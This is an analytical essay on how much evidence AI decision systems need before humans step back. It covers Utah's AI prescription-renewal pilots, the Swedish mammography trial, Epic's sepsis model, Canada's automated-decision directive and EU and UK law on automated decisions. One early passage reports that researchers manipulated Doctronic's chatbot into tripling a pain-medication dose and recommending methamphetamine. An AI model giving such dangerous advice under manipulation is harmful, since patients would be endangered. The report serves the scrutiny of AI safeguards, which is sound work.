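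Doctronic, however, states in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, an AI that always asks about side effects may be more careful than current practice, even if it falls short of the board's ideal. The comparison depends on how often Utah's physicians reassess a patient before a refill, and neither side offers data on this.

Researchers tricked Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a patient's dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). Utah's version has some additional safeguards. Good results with ordinary patients are little evidence that a system is secure against such attacks, because an attacker searches for the rare inputs that make it fail.

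The physicians also worry about accountability. Every renewal names a licensed physician as the prescriber, but in the later phases that physician may never have seen the case. Patients can still sue, but the state agreed not to discipline a physician whose only role in a renewal is being the named prescriber.

### What 100 clean cases can establish

Each of Utah's stages ends after a set number of patients, so one can calculate which error rates it could rule out. If the AI's true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. Under this *rule of three*, one can be 95 per cent confident after n cases without an error that the true rate is below about 3/n.

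| Cases without an error | Highest plausible error rate | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | End of Nolla's stage 1 |
| 250 | 1.2% | End of Doctronic's original phase 1 |
| 500 | 0.6% | End of Nolla's stage 2 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | End of Doctronic's original phase 2 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Needed to show 1 error in 10,000 |

For acne cream, a 3 per cent rate of wrong prescriptions may be tolerable if doctors find the mistakes within a week. Doctronic's list includes blood thinners, where a wrong renewal could lead to a stroke or a serious bleed. If the acceptable rate of such errors is 1 in 10,000, then 1,250 patients supply about 4 per cent of the evidence needed. (For brakes and flight controls, which must fail far more rarely still, testing alone can't supply it at all.)

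These limits assume that the doctors never disagree with the AI, but Nolla's target is only 95 per cent agreement. If the doctors disagree in 5 of the first 100 cases, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10 per cent. If the true rate were 8 per cent, the AI would still have about an 18 per cent chance of meeting the target over those 100 cases.

The requirement of no serious adverse events is also weaker than it looks in the first stage, because two doctors approve each prescription before the patient receives it and should stop the dangerous ones. A clean record shows that the AI is safe with two doctors checking it, not that it is safe alone. The agreement rate does measure the AI, but it may be too high because the doctors see the AI's prescription before making their own judgment, which invites automation bias. A better test would have them choose a treatment before they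 see the AI's choice.

Evidence from before the launch can help, within limits. Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*), but he gave no error count. If there were no errors, the true error rate on similar cases would be below 0.03 per cent. Doctronic's proposal cites a company study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2 per cent of the time. That is weak evidence of how well the AI would handle renewing a drug that someone has taken for years.

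The mix of cases matters as much as the number. Under Doctronic's original terms, the whole list of about 200 drugs could move to the next phase after 250 patients. If only five of them took blood thinners, a perfect record on those five would still be consistent with a true error rate of up to 45 per cent for that group. Utah has since changed the terms so that each group of drugs advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. The state also removed butalbital, which treats headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, from the list.

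### The Swedish mammography trial

Sweden's trial of AI in breast cancer screening produced much stronger evidence for a smaller shift of authority to the AI. Between 2021 and 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard practice in much of Europe. In the other group, an AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI marked suspicious areas on the riskier mammograms.

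The AI therefore determined how much human attention a scan received, but it could not clear a woman or diagnose cancer. If it gave too low a score to a scan that showed a tumour, a radiologist could still find it.

In *The Lancet Digital Health*, Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. Gommers and colleagues (2026) then reported the *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnosed between screenings, in *The Lancet*. The earlier screening had missed some of these.

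| | AI and one or two radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found more cancers without raising more false alarms. Interval cancers were 12 per cent less common with the AI, but this could be chance, because the data fit anything from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept the AI if they could rule out a 20 per cent increase, which they could.

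The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, which are those that appear between screenings. If the extra cancers had all been ones that would otherwise have appeared in that interval, the two numbers would have been about equal. Some of the rest would probably have been found at the next screening, so the AI found them earlier. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. The trial can't yet separate these groups, so the rise in sensitivity from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent may overstate the benefit.

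Utah's method measures agreement with doctors, which assumes that the doctors are correct. Under that method, this AI would have scored lower for pointing out a tumour that two radiologists had missed. The Swedish trial counted cancers instead, so it could show an improvement on the doctors.

Counting outcomes requires far more patients. In the control group, fewer than 2 women in 1,000 had an interval cancer, so a group of 500, the size at which Nolla leaves full review, would average less than one case. Counting outcomes also takes time, because an interval cancer may appear up to two years after the scan.

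The trial supports using one radiologist instead of two for most scans, but it doesn't support removing the last radiologist, even for scans that score 1, because a radiologist read every scan in the trial. It also tested only one AI system on one make of mammography machine in one country.

### Epic's sepsis model

A good result in one place may not hold in another. The US health-records company Epic sold hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a condition needing urgent treatment in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. The model scores each patient's risk every few minutes and can alert staff. Epic built it with data from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders published a thorough test.

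In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Their main measure was the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, which would be 0.5 if the model were guessing.

| | Result |
|---|---|
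| Epic's reported performance | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Measured performance in Michigan | 0.63 |
| Patients with sepsis whom the model missed | 67% |
| Hospital stays with an alert | 18% |
| Alerts for patients who had sepsis | 12% |

Staff would have had to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis, and they would still have missed two-thirds of the cases.

Distribution shift explains part of the gap, since Michigan's patients, staff and records differed from those in Epic's data. Epic also defined sepsis differently, relying partly on billing codes. Before relying on a reported accuracy, a hospital therefore has to check whether its patients are similar to those in the developer's data and whether the developer measured the outcome the hospital cares about.

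A further problem was that the model's inputs included things doctors do when they already suspect an infection, such as ordering antibiotics. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024) found that the model ranked patients correctly 87 per cent of the time using scores from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62 per cent using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 per cent, barely better than chance, using only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent skill therefore came from the doctors' own suspicions. If a hospital gave such a model more authority and had doctors check patients less often, the model would lose the information that made it seem accurate.

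Distribution shift can also happen within one hospital. When Covid-19 reached the United States in 2020, many patients had fevers and fast breathing without the bacterial infections the model had mostly been trained on. Wong, Cao and colleagues reported in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) that daily alerts across the 24 hospitals rose by 43 per cent while the number of patients fell by 35 per cent. The University of Michigan switched the model off in April 2020.

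In 2022, Epic changed the model's inputs and its definition of sepsis, and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it. Local training reduces the mismatch between the training data and a hospital's patients, but those patients can still change afterward.

### How soon a sample would reveal a problem

The Covid-19 shift was easy to notice because the number of alerts per patient more than doubled. A hospital can track the number of alerts, or its patients' ages and symptoms, from day to day without knowing which alerts are right. A change in these measures shows that something is different, but not whether errors have increased. The number of alerts can also stay the same while more of them are for the wrong patients. Someone has to check cases to find out whether the system is making more errors.

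Nolla's third stage relies on a doctor checking 10 per cent of prescriptions each month. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, of which the doctor checks 100, and has had an error rate of 1 per cent. Suppose also that the company raises an alarm if the monthly sample contains four or more errors. If the error rate stayed at 1 per cent, this would cause a false alarm about once every four and a half years. The table shows what happens if the error rate rises.

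| New error rate | Chance of an alarm each month | Average time to an alarm | Extra wrong prescriptions by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14% | 7.1 months | 71 |
| 3% | 35% | 2.8 months | 57 |
| 5% | 74% | 1.3 months | 54 |
| 10% | 99% | 1 month | 91 |

These times assume that the doctor recognises every error in the sample. Weekly checks would reveal a sudden collapse sooner than monthly ones. If the error rate jumped to 20 per cent, the first weekly batch of 25 cases would contain about five errors. Weekly checks would help much less with a small rise, because the total number of cases checked limits how soon the doctor can detect it.

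For the same reason, a fixed percentage is a poor way to set sample size. If Nolla issued only 100 prescriptions a month, the doctor would review ten. Even with an alarm at two errors, the doctor would take more than two years on average to notice a rise in the error rate from 1 to 3 per cent, and the pilot lasts one year. A company with 100,000 prescriptions a month would have to review 10,000, far more than it needs. A minimum number of reviews would protect patients better than a minimum share. Nolla's doctors also look at every reported side effect, which should reveal the more obvious errors sooner.

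### Whether people notice a silent decline

Some companies may hope to skip formal counting, assuming that people who work with an AI every day will notice when it gets worse. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, examined this with data from 60 people who inspected phone screens for scratches with an automated aid. Participants first learned how reliable the aid was, either 75 or 90 per cent. Over 100 further screens, its reliability then stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. Participants checked each of its answers and pressed a button once they thought it had become less reliable.

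The researchers calculated how large a drop was needed for a 50 per cent chance that someone had pressed the button.

| Screens inspected | Aid started at 75% | Aid started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10.1 points | 9.7 points |
| 60 | 6.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 80 | 4.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |

People needed a bigger drop in reliability to become suspicious of the aid that had started out better, although the difference was statistically clear only from 80 screens onwards. They may have put the first few errors of a reliable aid down to bad luck.

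Participants were quicker to suspect the 75 per cent aid than the 90 per cent aid whether or not reliability had declined, so its lower figures don't mean that people judged it more accurately. In the fitted model, a typical participant had a 31 per cent chance of reporting a decline in the 75 per cent aid within 100 screens when nothing had changed, compared with 9 per cent for the 90 per cent aid. When reliability really fell by 5 points, the chances were 68 and 55 per cent respectively.

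Medical staff would probably do worse than the participants, who knew that a decline was possible, checked every answer, and could see whether a screen was scratched. A doctor who reviews one prescription in ten has fewer cases to judge from and often never learns how the patient did. The declines that matter in medicine can also be smaller. A drop from 99 to 97 per cent accuracy is only 2 points, but it triples the number of errors. Tan and colleagues recommend showing people a summary of the system's recent performance, so that they don't have to infer a trend from scattered errors.

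### When to widen authority and when to withdraw it

The two steps in Nolla's plan need different amounts of evidence. In stage 2, a doctor still looks at every prescription within about a week, so a mistake with an acne cream is likely to be caught while it is easy to correct. One hundred good cases may be enough for that step. In stage 3, nobody looks at most prescriptions unless the patient complains, so an error could continue for months. That step should need a much better record, but Nolla has described the same 95 per cent target for both.

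For blood thinners, even the first step is risky, because a patient may take the wrong dose before the physician's review. A state that wanted to extend these pilots to such drugs could decide what error rate is tolerable given the harm of an error, then use the rule of three to find how many error-free cases that requires. If it requires 30,000, physicians should keep approving those renewals until that evidence exists, or the drug should stay off the list. Where the AI might also do better than doctors, a randomised trial like Sweden's is worth the expense, because the rate at which the AI agrees with doctors can't show whether it does better.

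The evidence also has to cover the version in use. In its proposal, Doctronic promises regular updates and plans to feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training. An update may fix some errors and introduce others, so 250 good cases with the old version don't automatically count as evidence for the new one. The company could rerun a fixed set of past cases after each update, and return to full review for a while if the answers change much.

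Withdrawing authority should take less evidence than granting it, because a mistaken withdrawal mostly takes up doctors' time. In the sampling example, setting the alarm at three errors instead of four would cause a false alarm about once a year. But the doctor would notice a rise in the error rate from 1 to 3 per cent in 1.7 months instead of 2.8, and about 34 extra patients would get a wrong prescription before then, instead of 57.

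Utah requires companies to report a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the AI then goes back to full physician review. A slow fall in agreement doesn't automatically trigger this response, nor does a sudden change in how often the AI approves requests or in the kind of patients it handles. A change of this kind could have given hospitals an early warning about the sepsis model. The state can still step in under its general power to end a pilot.

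A company can go back to full review only if it has enough doctors to do it. Otherwise it has to stop prescribing. Acne patients can wait a few weeks for a cream, but someone about to run out of a blood thinner can't wait that long. A company that renews such drugs therefore needs doctors on call before it lets the AI renew them without review.

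## Canada's rules for automated government decisions

Canada's federal government has one set of rules for automated decisions, including those on visas, benefits and permits, whereas Utah agrees separate terms with each company. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019, assigns each system one of four levels, based partly on whether the effects of its decisions are reversible. The level determines whether a person must make the final decision.

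The Directive is an instruction to government departments from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, not an act of Parliament. It covers about 97 institutions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Directive applies when software makes, or helps an officer make, an *administrative decision*, which is one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. This includes sorting applications by complexity if the software sets the criteria, but not applying an age limit set by regulation, because that takes no judgement. The Directive excludes the tax agency, the armed forces, national security systems, and systems from before April 2020 that departments have not changed significantly.

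### The four levels

The table summarises the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* as it stood in 2024.

| Level | Impact | Usual effects of a decision | Who decides | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | The system may decide without direct human involvement | Nobody in particular |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | As for Level I | Nobody in particular |
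| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A human makes the final decision | The head of the department |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | As for Level III | The Treasury Board |

On the ten-level scale of automation, the Directive therefore allows at most level 5 (approval) for its two higher impact levels and up to level 10 for the two lower ones.

The Secretariat has revised the Directive since then. Its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed keeping the dividing line between Levels II and III. People would also check the quality of Level I and II systems and be able to override them, and at higher levels they would review the system's output for accuracy. Its *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* gave late spring 2025 as the planned publication date. Its scoring guidance of May 2026 confirms that how much humans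 are involved still depends on the level, but doesn't restate where the line falls.

### How a questionnaire sets the level

Departments fill in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and their points determine the level, so they don't choose it themselves from these descriptions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lists 65 questions about risk.

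| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

A score of up to 25 per cent of the maximum gives Level I, 26 to 50 per cent gives Level II, 51 to 75 per cent gives Level III, and anything higher gives Level IV.

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover *mitigation*, which includes consultation, data quality, audit trails, privacy and ways to challenge a decision. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of these points (62 or more), the Secretariat deducts 15 per cent from its risk score. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a system for managing employment insurance work that scored 30 for risk and 29 for mitigation. It got no deduction, but its risk score was still low enough for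 Level I.

### Can mitigation remove the human decision?

Suppose a project scores 90 points for risk. That is 53 per cent of the maximum, so the project is at Level III and a human must make the final decision. With 62 mitigation points, the score falls by 15 per cent to 76.5, which is 45 per cent of the maximum, and the project is at Level II. If the Secretariat meant a reduction of 15 percentage points, the result would be 38 per cent, which is still Level II.

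The level presumably depends on the score after the deduction, since the deduction would otherwise have no purpose, though the guidance doesn't state this outright. If so, any project that scores between 86 and 99 points for risk no longer requires a human decision if it has good mitigation.

The same guidance states that carrying out mitigation measures "does not alter the impact level assigned to a project". This is compatible with the deduction because it refers to the measures that a department must take once it has a level. The guidance adds that only a new assessment can change the level. Departments have to complete the assessment twice, at the start of the design and again before launch. A department that gets Level III the first time can therefore add measures, answer the mitigation questions again and launch at Level II.

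There is a reasonable case for giving some credit for such measures, because a wrong decision does less harm if applicants can easily challenge it. Safety engineers also accept a lower integrity level for a pressure-relief system when operators stop most pressure rises by hand. But their credit depends on how much risk the operators remove, while Canada's deduction is 15 per cent whichever measures earned it. Consultation is worth up to 10 points, and privacy measures earn points too, although strong privacy protection does not help someone whose benefit a machine wrongly stopped.

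The cut-off also makes small differences matter too much. The project in the example needs a human to make every final decision if it has 61 mitigation points, but not if it has 62.

### How little reversibility counts

Every level's description mentions reversibility, but it has little effect on the score. It is one topic in the impact area, alongside others such as rights, health and income. The 20 questions in that area are worth 2.6 points each on average, or 1.5 per cent of the total. Even if a question on reversibility were worth 5 points, going from the lowest-scoring answer to the highest would add only 3 percentage points. Each level spans about 25 percentage points, so the answer would change the level only for projects already close to a boundary.

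The impact area as a whole has a similar problem. A system with the worst possible answer to all 20 questions gets 52 points, or 31 per cent, which is well inside Level II. It needs another 34 points from questions about the data, the algorithm and the project to reach Level III. The questions about data are worth slightly more in total than those about how the decision affects people. A simple system that uses little sensitive data could therefore have severe, irreversible effects and still be allowed to make decisions without a human.

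Adding up points also treats reversibility as separate from severity. An irreversible effect adds the same number of points whether someone loses a parking space or a home. In the expected-loss formula for the pump alarm, by contrast, being able to undo an error matters more when the error does more harm. The Directive could fix this by placing any decision with severe and irreversible effects at Level III or higher, whatever the rest of its score.

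When a department doesn't know the answer to a question, it must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a measure it can't confirm, but it can understate the risk when applied to risk questions. For example, if a project would score 90 points with full information, but the department doesn't know the answers to three risk questions worth 2 points each, the project will score 84. That is just under 50 per cent, so the project moves from Level III to Level II.

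Outside reviewers might catch this. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), a reviewer should first check the answers to confirm the level and go no further until the department has dealt with any discrepancies. But the Directive requires a peer review only from Level II upwards, so nobody has to check a project that a department has wrongly scored at Level I.

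### The visa system that can only say yes

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), lets its software approve some applications but never refuse one, a limit the levels don't capture. Its *Uses of technology across the department* lists this arrangement for visitor visas from overseas, permanent residence for spouses and several kinds of work permit.

An applicant must be both *eligible*, which for a visitor includes having enough money and being likely to leave when the visa ends, and *admissible*, which depends on security and criminal checks. According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, software identifies routine applications, which an officer would very probably approve, and approves their eligibility. It sends the rest to officers, who assess eligibility themselves. In both cases, an officer then does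 the security and criminal checks and makes the final decision. The officer can overturn the software's approval.

The visa model is a decision tree, a series of if-then rules that staff can read. Some of the rules come from officers and others from machine learning on past applications. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the impact assessment and a peer review by Canada's National Research Council. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but IRCC kept decision trees because they are easier to explain.

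The assessment also states that officers see neither the software's rules nor its analysis. This should reduce automation bias, although an officer who has to assess someone's eligibility may guess that the software did not approve the application. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) explains that officers also fully review a share of the applications that the software selects for approval. This makes the guess less reliable, but the main purpose is to check whether the software is working as intended. Like Utah's reviews, these reviews measure only the software's agreement with people.

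For a few schemes, IRCC has gone further and let software make the whole approval decision. One is the electronic travel authorisation, and another was a temporary measure for emergency travel from Ukraine. Both use only rules that officers wrote, and both approve some applications without sending them to an officer.

### Why approvals and refusals get different treatment

If IRCC wrongly approves someone, the visitor may stay illegally, whereas a wrong refusal harms the applicant, who may miss a wedding or a job. The software's wrong approvals are also easier to correct, because an officer looks at every visa file after the software has approved eligibility and can still stop the visa. If the software could refuse people by itself, the applicant would have to notice the mistake and challenge it or apply again.

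Even if a wrong refusal costs more than a wrong approval, that alone would not justify a complete ban on automated refusals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a full review by an officer costs 10, a wrong approval 500 and a wrong refusal 2,000, and that officers never make mistakes. Software should then approve an application by itself if the chance that the applicant is ineligible is below 2 per cent (10/500), and refuse one by itself if the chance that the applicant is eligible is below 0.5 per cent (10/2,000). The standard for refusing is four times as strict, but some applications might meet it.

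In practice, few refusals would qualify for automation. According to the peer review, refusals are a relatively small share of the data, so the software has fewer examples to learn from, and it would need to find groups of applicants whom officers refuse more than 99.5 per cent of the time. Automating those refusals would save little time. IRCC would also have to explain each one, because from Level II upwards the Directive requires a meaningful explanation when a department denies someone a benefit or service. A full explanation would be difficult because IRCC keeps its rules secret to prevent fraud.

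IRCC's assessment placed the visa system at Level II. It described the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the software can only approve applications. As with limited braking in a car, restricting what the software may do lowered its grade. The Directive lets a Level II system decide without direct human involvement, so the rule that only officers may refuse a visa comes from IRCC's design, not the Directive's table. IRCC would need a new assessment before it let the software refuse people. This might give a higher level, but for the reasons above, changing the answers on rights and reversibility might not add enough points.

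### Whether sorting can harm people it never refuses

Critics think the assessment understates the effect of automated sorting. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports the view that sorting shapes outcomes long before an officer signs a refusal. This can happen even if every approval the software makes is correct.

Suppose 1,000 eligible people apply from each of two countries, and officers wrongly refuse 10 per cent of the eligible applicants they review. Without software, they wrongly refuse 100 applicants from each country. Now suppose the software approves the eligibility of 600 applicants from the first country but only 200 from the second, because it has less data on that country's applicants, and officers let these approvals stand.

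| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Eligibility approved by software | 600 | 200 |
| Reviewed by officers | 400 | 800 |
| Wrong refusals | 40 | 80 |

An officer made every refusal, yet applicants from the second country are now twice as likely as those from the first to be wrongly refused. They are still better off than they were without the software, unless officers become so suspicious of the files it passes over that they wrongly refuse more than 12.5 per cent of the eligible applicants they see. The second country would then have more than 100 wrong refusals, and its applicants would be better off without the software. Refusal rates for each country, before and after the software's introduction, would help to show whether it is helping or harming these applicants.

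Das and colleagues looked for the effects on applicants in posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. One poster was pregnant and wanted her parents with her for the birth in November, but IRCC had refused their earlier application and she feared a second refusal. Others compared waiting times of 270 to 400 days and used one another's cases to try to work out how much money was enough. Das and colleagues argue that "little to no impact" doesn't fit experiences like these.

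The posts are weak evidence about the software. People with problems are more likely to post, only about 5 per cent of the posts were in the groups specific to visitor visas, and the writers rarely knew whether a machine had handled their file. The long waits might be even longer without the software. But the posts do show a weakness in how the Directive treats reversibility. Being able to apply again doesn't make a refusal reversible if the new visa arrives too late, such as in January for a birth in November. The assessment should cover whether someone can correct the decision before the applicant needs it.

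The value of a human refusal also depends on whether the officer reads the file, which a rule that only people may refuse doesn't guarantee. Since 2018 IRCC has used Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that condenses applications so that officers can work through them faster. Das and colleagues recount that immigration lawyers complained that officers sometimes relied on the summary and sent refusals with generic reasons. IRCC answers, correctly, that Chinook is not AI and makes no decisions, but an officer who decides quickly from a summary may still miss the document that would have changed the result.

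### Compliance and reviews

IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a question from a member of Parliament, lists seven published assessments, all rated Level II. They cover visas, work permits, refugee sponsorship and fraud detection. IRCC reported that neither it nor any of its employees had been found in breach of the Directive, and that it had published more assessments than any other department.

The clean record would be more convincing if there were signs of strict enforcement. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, in *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, noted that the Secretariat had never taken disciplinary action under the Directive. Departments had by then published only five assessments. Bitar and colleagues, who worked on the policy at the Secretariat, attributed the low number to the exclusion of older systems and the demands of the pandemic, but added that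 many institutions might not have known about the Directive. Those institutions could have broken it without anyone recording a breach.

The visa system also shows that a department can meet a requirement without getting much protection from it. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) comes with a peer review from 2018, before the Directive existed, and IRCC states that this review doesn't cover everything the Directive requires. Das and colleagues found that the review mostly assessed the modelling, not how officers make decisions. They also found that only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a long written answer, and that many of the documents behind the answers, such as those on bias testing, are not public.

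The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) announced changes resulting from the third review. Departments must now publish the assessment, and the peer review or a summary of it, before they launch a system. The Directive also covers decisions about government employees, such as hiring. It does not give people a right to opt out of automated decisions, a point on which Bitar and colleagues contrasted it with European law.

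Bitar and colleagues also warned that automation bias could undermine the human decisions that the Directive requires at Levels III and IV. The Secretariat's 2024 proposals would address part of this problem by requiring departments to record complaints and every time a person overrides the system, and to use these records to find faults. The override records would help to show whether people ever disagree with the system. If they almost never do, the system may be very accurate or nobody may be checking it, and the department would need to review a sample of cases independently to find out which.

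AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls for continuous monitoring, more human oversight and a mandatory *safety case*, as in nuclear power and aviation. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use. That would be excessive for a tool that approves routine visitor visas, but for a system with irreversible effects it would address a gap in the questionnaire. The questionnaire asks departments to describe the risk of an error but does not set an error rate that the system must meet before it may decide alone.

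## Credit scoring and the European right to human involvement

In Canada, a system's points determine whether a person must make the decision. In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main privacy law, instead gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing". The right applies however accurate the machine is, so it can entitle someone to a human decision-maker who makes more mistakes than the machine.

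### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely consumers are to repay their debts. It compares each person with others who have similar characteristics, and sends the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

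If the lender alone made the decision, OQ could not get a full explanation. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, but that duty would not apply to SCHUFA, and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. A German court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be the decision.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the judgment, the German court had found that too low a score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. Treating the score as only preparation would have let companies escape Article 22 by dividing the work between them. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory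 acts can be automated individual decisions* that the scoring agency, not just the lender, must now comply.

On the ten-level scale of automation, a credit score is at most a suggestion, since the bank is free to ignore it. But the Court looked at what usually happens after a bank receives the score, which makes it harder for a company to avoid the law by adding a clerk who always agrees with the score. The ruling also seems to cover a clerk who checks every file carefully and finds that the score is nearly always right, because the pattern of decisions is the same. It doesn't specify how often a bank must follow the score to count as relying on it "strongly". A bank that overrides one low score in 200 is presumably covered, but a bank that overrides one in five can't be sure whether it is.

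### What Article 22 allows

The Court reads Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody objects. A company may still automate a significant decision completely in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and a company;
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights;
- the person has explicitly consented.

In each case, the person must be able to give their point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health, religion and ethnic origin. The German court thought national law might authorise SCHUFA's scoring, but had doubts because the statute regulated the use of scores and not their creation. The Court of Justice left that question to the German court.

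Unless an exception applies, a person must play a real part in the decision before it takes effect. If one applies, the software may refuse the loan by itself, and a person reviews the case only if the applicant asks. This costs less than reviewing every case, but it helps only those who complain. Suppose a lender's software wrongly refuses 1,000 people, a tenth of them contest the refusal, and reviewers correct 60 per cent of those cases. Sixty people get their loans. Improving the software to make 10 per cent fewer wrong refusals would help 100, including people who would never have complained.

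Applicants can't contest a decision effectively if they don't know its basis. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. OQ had also been refused information on trade secret grounds.

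### Reforms in the EU and the United Kingdom

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22, as part of its Digital Omnibus package, so that the contract exception would apply even where a human could have made the decision. Industry supporters called this a clarification, and they had a point. A bank can almost always hire more clerks, so the exception covers almost nothing if automation is "necessary" only when no human could do the job.

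Critics saw a larger change. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from a general ban, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, made a similar criticism. Governments then began to amend the proposal. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of their first compromise text no longer contained the change to Article 22. By late April 2026, the governments were discussing a second compromise. The existing article continues to apply unless the EU adopts a new one.

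The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as one from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. According to Chambers and Partners' *Key provisions of the Data Use and Access Act 2025*, the restriction now covers only significant decisions based at least partly on sensitive data. People must still be able to find out about other automated decisions, comment on them, contest them and get a human to intervene. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so having someone click "confirm" should not be enough to avoid these duties.

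EU and UK law may give similar results for an ordinary loan application, because an EU lender can often rely on the contract exception. The difference is greater for a company like SCHUFA, which scores people who may have no contract with it. EU law requires the company to have an exception before it produces a score that effectively decides the matter, while UK law allows such a score by default if the company uses no sensitive data and provides the required safeguards.

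### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of AI systems as well as their use. It classes certain uses as high-risk, and Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that these include assessing people's creditworthiness but not detecting financial fraud. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use".

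Risk here corresponds to error cost, and autonomy to the level of automation. Context can include who the overseer is, how much time they have and whom the decision affects. A tool that ranks loan files for a clerk to read might need only a clear display and some training. If the same tool refused loans by itself, the developer would have to provide a way to notice unusual patterns and reverse refusals. The article contains no formula for combining the three factors, so developers have to justify their choice.

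Under the EU AI Act, people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, notice anomalies, override a result and stop the system safely. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Letting them see the system fail during training probably counters this bias better than a warning in a manual. For systems that identify people remotely from faces or other biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The second confirmation adds little if both people look at the same blurred photograph.

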